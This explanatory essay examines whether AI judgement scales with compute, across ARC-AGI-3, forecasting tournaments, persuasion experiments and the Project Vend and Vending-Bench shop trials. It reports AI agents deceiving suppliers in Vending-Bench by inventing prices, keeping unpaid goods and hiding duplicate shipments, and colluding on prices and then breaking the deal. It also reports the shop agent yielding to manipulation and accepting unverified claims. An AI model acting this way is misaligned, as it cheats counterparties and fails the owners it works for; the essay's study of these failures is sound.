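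In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts harnesses that use general settings available to any customer but rules out software written for the benchmark. Researchers at Duke University had already shown the problem with such software. Their hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another, because they had supplied a strategy that suited only some of the games. OpenAI's adapter contains no such strategy.

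Astra's 62.7 per cent is the right figure for comparing it with earlier models. Many reports instead compare its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The 99.9 per cent is better evidence of what Astra can do, because customers can use Astra with its memory intact.

The adapter mostly revealed an ability that training had already produced. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and the adapter restored access to that reasoning. The higher score therefore doesn't show that judgement improved without more compute, even though the model was the same and used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved both ways. For forecasters, this means that a low score can reflect a fault in the surrounding software, which engineers may be able to fix in weeks without new hardware.

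### Did developers buy the scores?

The simplest explanation of the rising scores is that compute and training to reason produced a real ability to handle new problems. The o3 results and the poor performance of models that do not reason support this explanation. But ARC Prize's figures do not include training compute, so they cannot show how much of the rise between March and September came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

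Another explanation is that developers trained their models on similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles in the ARC format and solve them, an automatic check can pick out the correct solutions, and the developers can train the model on the reasoning that led to them. Repeating this millions of times would cover most of the kinds of puzzle in the test. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two sets, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a puzzle, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. The model had evidently seen ARC data, though this does not show how much it was trained on similar puzzles.

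The designers of the third set tried to keep such practice from helping by making the private games different from the public ones. Opus 5 may still have benefited, since Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder compares its results with those on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 clearly beat Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it did about as well as Fable 5. It worked out the rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

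Under Chollet's definition, such practice should count against a model because it adds to the prior knowledge in the formula's denominator. The published scores are not corrected for this. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, so it learned very efficiently once a game had begun. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many similar games it had played before. *PotARCin* (2026) takes a different approach to the first set of puzzles, testing whether a model that has found a puzzle's rule can reuse it in closely related cases.

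Practice on the format seems unlikely to explain all of Astra's success, because every game had its own rules, and knowing the genre would not reveal them. People also get better at new games by playing old ones, and we usually count that as learning.

A more serious doubt is whether the puzzles measure as much as their designers hoped. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may test aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet had conceded in 2019 that nobody had checked whether scores predicted success at anything else. The third set is supposed to test four abilities, including setting goals, but each game has a fixed way to win that a designer chose in advance, and the player has to discover it. That is harder than playing Go, where the rules state the goal, but much easier than an underspecified task such as tidying up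 the accounts. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the designer has already worked out the payoffs, and the player only has to find them.

The series counts against one prediction that a defender of Smith's view might make, that progress will not reduce the rate at which new failures appear. Models that had done well on one set did fail on the next. But it took about five years for a model to pass 85 per cent on the first set and at most 16 months for one to reach 90 per cent on the second. On the third, Astra reached 62.7 per cent, or 99.9 with the adapter, in less than six months.

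ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. When it launched the third set, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it acknowledges that the games have predictable mechanics and fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Chollet's 2024 criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which would require its graders to decide what counts as a good result.

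## Forecasting tournaments between people and machines

To forecast whether a government will fall next month or what oil will cost in September, people have to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, which is a large part of what we usually call judgement. Unlike the answer to an ARC-AGI puzzle, which its designer knows in advance, the answers to these questions are not known until later, when the forecasts can be checked against events. Since 2024, two organisations have regularly compared AI systems with strong human forecasters on such questions.

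### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

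The score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 80 per cent and says so, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 100 or 60 per cent instead, it rises to 0.20.

A language model may have read about any event that has already happened, so the questions must still be open when it makes its forecast. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ForecastBench* that asking only about events after the end of a model's training data is not enough, because estimates of that date can be wrong, later training may add newer facts, and developers have financial reasons to exaggerate their models' accuracy.

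### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, draws its questions from nine sources. Four are websites where people bet on events or pool their forecasts, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and these supply "market" questions. The other five are databases, and a program uses templates to turn their figures into "dataset" questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent by a given date.

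To compare models with people, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, who had been consistently accurate in earlier tournaments. Each person answered 20 questions chosen at random from a set of 200. The superforecasters had nine days and could discuss the questions during the second half. The researchers scored the median forecast of each group:

| Forecaster, 2024 | Brier score |
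|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd's forecast on market questions | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the crowd's forecast | 0.136 |

The best model therefore only matched the public, and it needed the crowd's forecasts to do so. Giving models recent news articles did not improve their scores. The comparison favoured people somewhat, since a group's median forecast is usually more accurate than those of most of its members. But the researchers also combined nine forecasts from three models, and none of these combinations reached the top ten.

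### Did bigger models forecast better?

Karger and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to forecast better. The correlation between the logarithm of training compute and the Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.67. On their fitted line, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a Brier score about 0.028 lower, slightly more than the gap between the best model and the superforecasters.

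Extending the line suggested that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 95 per cent interval ran from about 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁸, almost a 900-fold range, and the correlation was barely significant (p = 0.046). As with chess ratings, methods improved while compute grew, so the trend attributed to compute includes gains from better methods.

They found a similar but more clearly significant correlation (−0.68, p = 0.003) with scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that were better at general conversation were usually better at forecasting too, although developers had not built them as forecasters. This is some evidence against the idea that this kind of judgement advances independently of models' other abilities.

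### Level with the superforecasters?

The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so newer models have answered different questions from them. A model's raw score could improve because its questions were easier, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For a dataset question, which has no market price, the estimate depends on how well other forecasters did.

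Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the calculation for market questions. On the 57 that had been resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The institute adds the market's average score over all questions, 0.0769, and converts the result into a Brier Index:

100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0769)) ≈ 75.6

A perfect forecaster would score 100, and always answering 50 per cent would score 50.

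The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, ranks a system from the startup Cassi first among the AI entries. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 per cent. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because the test could miss a small real difference. Earlier that month the superforecasters were still first overall with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company.

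By 11 August, Cassi's system had moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, by 76.6 to 75.6. The institute regards these questions as the better test of human-like skill, because they often concern new, one-off events. Dataset questions suit machines, which can look up long series of figures quickly.

But on market questions, forecasters see the market's price before they answer and can simply copy it. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than that price. None demonstrably beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. Submitting the price unchanged would earn an index of about 70.9. The institute's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Most of a typical model's skill on these questions therefore came from the people who set the price.

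The objection is weaker against Cassi's system, which did about as well relative to the market price as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." When Dominus tested the system and the superforecasters individually, both beat the price, though only by about five points on the index.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, has criticised the comparison on other grounds. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure, that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, and that the difficulty adjustment is no substitute for having people and machines answer the same questions. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the last point is sound. The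 institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to bring the superforecasters back in autumn 2026.

### The Metaculus tournaments

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AI systems also came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds entered. They forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the outcome and the longer they had stayed close.

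The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The startup Preseen's AI had come third in the spring cup.

The win is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, its questions cover only about four months, and the final ranking does not show the winner's margin. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

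Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, compete against the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the spring round, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about time pressure.

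For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score depends on the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave it 80 per cent and the professionals 70, the bots score 13.4. A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each round:

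| Round | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals have been ahead in every round, but their latest lead is tiny compared with how much the scores vary between questions (p = 0.935). They did better as individuals, with four of the ten outscoring every bot. The bots showed no clear progress for a year, even as developers released stronger models, and then nearly closed the gap by the next round. A typical round has only about a hundred questions, so some of the early movement may have been noise.

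### The model and the system around it

A forecasting bot usually consists of one or more general language models and a program that organises their work. The institute describes how Cassi's system does this:

1. It breaks the question into smaller questions and writes search queries for them.
2. It gathers current information and filters out what is old or irrelevant.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
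4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes trying a similar system from the startup FutureSearch. The system was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had three agents running and had read 16 websites. After five minutes, it put the chance at 7 per cent.

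Combining forecasts helps because the Brier score penalises large errors disproportionately. Suppose one run gives an event a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 90. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, whereas a single forecast of 75 per cent has a penalty of 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, the average penalty is 0.585 and the combined forecast's is 0.5625. The combined forecast does better in both cases, but it cannot correct a mistake the two runs share. Adding weak forecasters can also make a team worse. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

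Some developers also correct for overconfidence. If events that a bot rated at 90 per cent have happened only 80 per cent of the time, its developer can reduce later forecasts of 90 per cent to 80 per cent. Developers disagree about how much these corrections help.

To find out how much depends on the model, Metaculus runs its own simple bots. Each searches for news, answers the same short prompt five times and combines the results, so the main difference between most of them is the model. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these bots came second out of 96 in the tournament, which left little room for more elaborate software to help. By spring 2026, the software around the model made a considerable difference. The best of Metaculus's bots came only 18th out of 173, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

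But good software still needs a good model. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey had all used recent OpenAI models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, the extra software brings forward an improvement that would have come with the next models anyway.

The spring round also gives cleaner evidence on compute than the correlation from 2024. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort with the same prompt, and all eight did better at the higher level. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 at high effort and 4.6 at standard effort, on a scale where zero is the average of all the bots. The pairs answered the same questions, so they are not eight independent tests. But only the amount of reasoning changed within each pair, so this is fairly direct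 evidence that more compute at the time of forecasting improves the forecast.

The extra compute may work partly by replacing judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* holds that AI's judgement is still generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than its author once thought. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Similarly, Deep Blue's search made up for its crude evaluation.

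### What the score leaves out

Forecasting tournaments give a question about a pop song the same weight as one about a war. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises ForecastBench for asking about chess players' ratings and Metaculus for asking about podcast rankings. In practice, much of the skill of forecasting is recognising which question to ask. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting startup Mantic, claims in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions. Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus tournaments test whether those questions are worth asking.

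The Brier score also barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a dam a 1 per cent chance of failing this year and another gives it 0.1 per cent. If the dam holds, their scores differ by about 0.0001, too little to notice on a leaderboard. The difference would matter a great deal to an insurer facing a billion-dollar loss, because the expected loss is $10 million on the first forecast and $1 million on the second.

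Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

Decisions also depend on what would happen under each option. A minister considering a flood barrier wants to know how it would change the risk, but most tournament questions are only about whether something will happen. Around late 2025, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts interviewed for *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, thought that AI was improving on these questions but was still behind the best superforecasters.

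FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast that takes ten minutes, while a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The minister could therefore afford to ask about twenty different barriers. Even with better answers to these conditional questions, she would still have to decide how much public money protecting a hundred homes is worth, which is the part of the decision that Agrawal and colleagues call judgement.

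## Persuading people and resisting persuasion

The minister with the flood barrier also has to win over voters and stand up to contractors who want a bigger project. Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that such social tasks, including persuasion, would resist automation. But these tasks require several abilities, and machines have acquired some faster than others. Language models can now influence people, and pass as people, at least as well as most humans can, but they are much less reliable when somebody puts pressure on them.

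### Cicero's two halves

In 2022 researchers at Meta presented Cicero, the first AI to play the board game Diplomacy at a human level. In the game, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private before every turn, then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies, but nobody has to keep a promise, so they also have to guess when an ally is lying.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues' *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how Cicero combined a planning program with a language model. The planning program used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do, then chose good moves for Cicero and moves to propose to its allies. The language model turned this plan into messages. For example, if Cicero was playing France and the plan needed an English fleet in the North Sea, the language model wrote England a friendly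 note proposing that move. Other programs filtered out messages that made no sense or contradicted the plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

The result is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems, because good moves also win games of Diplomacy. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between people and Cicero, and found that it consistently outplayed people but was limited at persuading and deceiving them. Its strategy was much better than its talk, which was possible because Meta had built the two separately. The later models in this section have no separate planner, so a single network both decides what to say and writes the words.

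### Passing as a person

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known recent version of Alan Turing's test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, far more often than they picked the real person.

GPT-4.5 managed this only when the researchers told it to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it as the human 36 per cent of the time. The same description raised a Llama model from 38 to 56 per cent. The models could already sound like this, but the researchers had worked out what sort of person would be convincing. It is also fairly easy to fool people for five minutes. Judges picked ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program,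 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o without a character to play.

### Does persuasiveness come with scale?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct measurement of whether a social ability grows with compute. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a model set up to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

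The models covered more than four orders of magnitude of training compute, which let the researchers estimate what an increase was worth. They also varied the models' instructions and post-training:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, identical post-training | 1.83 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
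| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.32 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o, same estimated compute | 3.50 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |

Persuasiveness therefore increases with scale when the method stays the same, but slowly. On the fitted line, a model would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much persuasiveness as GPT-4o did between its August 2024 and March 2025 versions. The March 2025 version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had both probably used much more compute. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable effect of scale, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

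The 12-draft method shows how developers can train for persuasion. The researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations, with records of how far each person's opinion had moved, to train a model to predict that movement. In new conversations, a chat model wrote several replies and the predicting model selected the one it predicted would move the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

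Hackenburg and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive AI this way. For each message, the small model generated a dozen replies, and a large model, a version of GPT-4o, chose which one to send. The result is good evidence that training for a specific target works, but it isn't an improvement achieved with compute held fixed.

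The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that has to produce a lot of evidence runs out of true claims to make.

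### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

None of this shows how models compare with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of the experiments, participants discussed a British policy issue by text with either a person or one of several leading models, without being told which.

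The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. One group came from the top tenth of a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000.

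| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching for 43 of the debaters consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked and check what the AI would have written at any point. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

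Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

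The AI therefore argued about as well per word as a champion debater, but sent five times as many words. As with Deep Blue, its advantage came largely from volume. Matching champion debaters at human speed is still impressive, and few people would have predicted it in 2013.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The three-to-one ratio is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 12 pence. The 15 pence gap is much better established.

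When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered its participants a new £1 and detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

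The contest also suited the AI in some ways. Canvassers mostly work face to face, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second, and the participants were strangers who had agreed to a long conversation for pay. A friend, a doctor or a local councillor might do much better than a stranger who debates well. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and also note that giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small decision.

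The researchers deliberately told the AI which position to argue for, which strategy to use and, in effect, what counted as success. This is the most important limit where judgement is concerned, because the AI did not have to decide whether the position was worth defending or whether a particular person ought to be left alone.

### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran the best-documented experiment on whether a model can resist human persuasion. In Project Vend, which Anthropic first described in June 2025, they put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could search the web, keep notes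 and email Andon's staff, who restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler.

The customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to outwit Claudius. They talked it into handing out discount codes, then persuaded it to apply those discounts to prices it had already quoted to others. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The cubes began as one employee's joke and became popular. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, and it made its biggest loss when it bought a batch and sold them for less than it had paid.

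Claudius also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When an employee asked why it offered staff a 25 per cent discount when they were 99 per cent of its customers, it agreed that this was an excellent point. It announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

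Claudius did refuse when the same employees tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances. Developers train models extensively to refuse such requests, but nobody had trained Claudius to refuse a colleague who wanted a 20 per cent discount.

### A new model and new rules

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. The shop did much better and largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money. But Anthropic and Andon had changed a good deal else at the same time, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains:

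| Trouble in the first phase | Change in the second |
|---|---|
| Selling goods for less than they cost | The stock list always showed what the shop had paid |
| Quoting low prices and fast delivery without checking | Instructions required research before any quote |
| Ordering goods before the customer had paid | Claudius could send payment links and collect the money first |
| Handing out discounts | Firmer instructions, and a second AI agent as chief executive |

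Any of these changes could have raised profits with the old model still in charge. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes and compares them to bureaucracy, which gives an organisation a memory of past mistakes. Profits may also have risen because employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Measuring how much the newer models contributed would require running the old model with the new tools and the newer models with the old tools, and neither company has published such a test.

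Adding an AI chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, tested whether more AI could supply the missing judgement. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, and giveaways halved. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credit, which also cost the shop money. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive. Cash and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, so they had much the same blind spots.

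The worst lapses in the second phase were more about whom to believe than about price. An employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. Both agents were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a fixed price until someone pointed out that the US has banned onion futures since 1958. When a customer reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the customer as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

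Anthropic also lent the shop to journalists at the Wall Street Journal. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, the agents there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

These failures are striking, but no human shopkeeper faced the same customers. Dozens of clever people spent months looking for weaknesses, shared the tricks that worked and risked nothing by trying. A new shop assistant might also have given in sometimes, though she would probably not have kept the discount codes after agreeing that they made no sense.

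Andon has since given its agents more to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent built on Claude manages $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. The founders say they expect parts of it to fail and want to learn from the failures.

### Holding the tools fixed

Andon's simulation, Vending-Bench 2, separates the effect of the model from the effect of its tools better than the real shop did, because every model gets the same tools. Each model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Some suppliers overcharge or substitute worse goods, customers demand refunds, and deliveries arrive late.

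The figures in this table come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and, for the three newest models, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September:

| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
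| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |

Opus 4.6 had the best score when it came out earlier in 2026, and the best score has nearly doubled since. Some of the improvement comes from resisting pressure better. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one that turned out to have gone out of business, and bought cans of soft drink for $2.40 each. The best models now keep negotiating or look for another supplier.

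But newer models do not always do better. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, though results vary so much between runs that this could be chance. Opus 4.8 made less than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's documentation for the model lists weak resistance to adversarial agents among the reasons. Companies do not publish how much compute these models used, so the table cannot show whether compute or better training produced the gains.

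Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's balance, though no person has earned that amount in the simulation. The record has been rising by about $822 a month. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach $63,000 in nearly five years, but AI scores on other tests have often risen faster than that.

A model can also raise its balance by taking advantage of others. Andon found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented past prices to bargain with and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier competition between models in which GPT-5.6 Sol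 proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

Andon's instructions say that only the bank balance counts and do not mention that a business should pay its bills, which a human manager would take for granted. The models have become better at achieving the goal they were given, but they still do not reliably meet unstated conditions like this one.

### Why did influence and resistance come apart?

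One interpretation is that developers can measure influence but not resistance. After a persuasive conversation, researchers know within minutes how far an opinion has moved, and they can use tens of thousands of such results to train a model or select its replies. Resistance requires knowing when to refuse, which depends on who is asking, whether they are telling the truth and what the shop's owner would want.

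A simple example shows why no fixed level of firmness is right. Suppose that refusing an honest customer's refund costs a shop $20 in lost business, and that paying a dishonest one costs $5. If p is the chance that the customer is honest, the shop should pay whenever

20 × p > 5 × (1 − p)

that is, whenever p is more than 20 per cent. If the item is a tungsten cube and the loss is $100, the shop should pay only when p is above about 83 per cent. A shopkeeper who always pays loses money on the cubes, and one who always refuses drives away honest customers over a bag of crisps. Besides estimating p, somebody has to work out what each mistake costs, and in Project Vend nobody had told Claudius.

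Anthropic suspects a simpler cause, which is that the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice because developers train models to be helpful. If so, Claudius may have been able to tell a bad deal from a good one and agreed to it anyway. That would explain why it kept offering discounts it could see were foolish, and why firmer instructions helped. The problem would also be easier to fix, since developers could train the next model to bargain harder.

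Both explanations are probably partly true. The trouble with the second is that the models Andon tested in September were no longer too nice and instead cheated their suppliers. Changing a model's general attitude may only replace one kind of mistake with another, unless the model can also tell which situation it is in. The onion contract and the imaginary election also look more like failures to check a claim than like kindness.

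A bank balance at the end of the year cannot show whether a model's judgement has improved or the model has only become less willing to grant requests. An experimenter could test this by giving models a mixture of fair and unfair requests and counting how often they grant unfair ones and refuse fair ones. If training had only made them less willing, they would grant fewer unfair requests but also refuse more fair ones. If larger models with the same training and tools made fewer errors of both kinds, that would be good evidence that this part of judgement also improves with compute.

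## AI agents doing research and writing software

In Project Vend, an agent ran a small shop. AI companies now give agents a growing part of their own research, and forecasts of very rapid progress usually assume that agents will eventually do nearly all of it. So far, agents have taken over some parts of research much faster than others.

A research project involves four jobs: choosing a question, designing a test that could answer it, doing the engineering, and judging what the result shows. A researcher who wonders whether chatbots become less accurate as conversations get longer, for example, first has to decide whether the question is worth several months of work. Then she has to choose which conversations to use and what counts as an error. The engineering is writing the code, running thousands of conversations and fixing whatever breaks. Finally, she has to decide whether a two-point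 drop in accuracy is real, whether something other than length could explain it, and whether to publish, investigate further or give up.

Engineering has a partial check because broken code usually produces an error message. In the other three jobs, someone has to decide what good work would look like.

### Two papers, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on every part of research except choosing the question. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

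They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about directly changing a language model's parameters to control its persona, meaning stable habits such as formality or caution. The other was about building an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The alarm had to go off when a model became materially less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the right answers.

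Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, rented graphics processors and $3,000 to spend on using the model.

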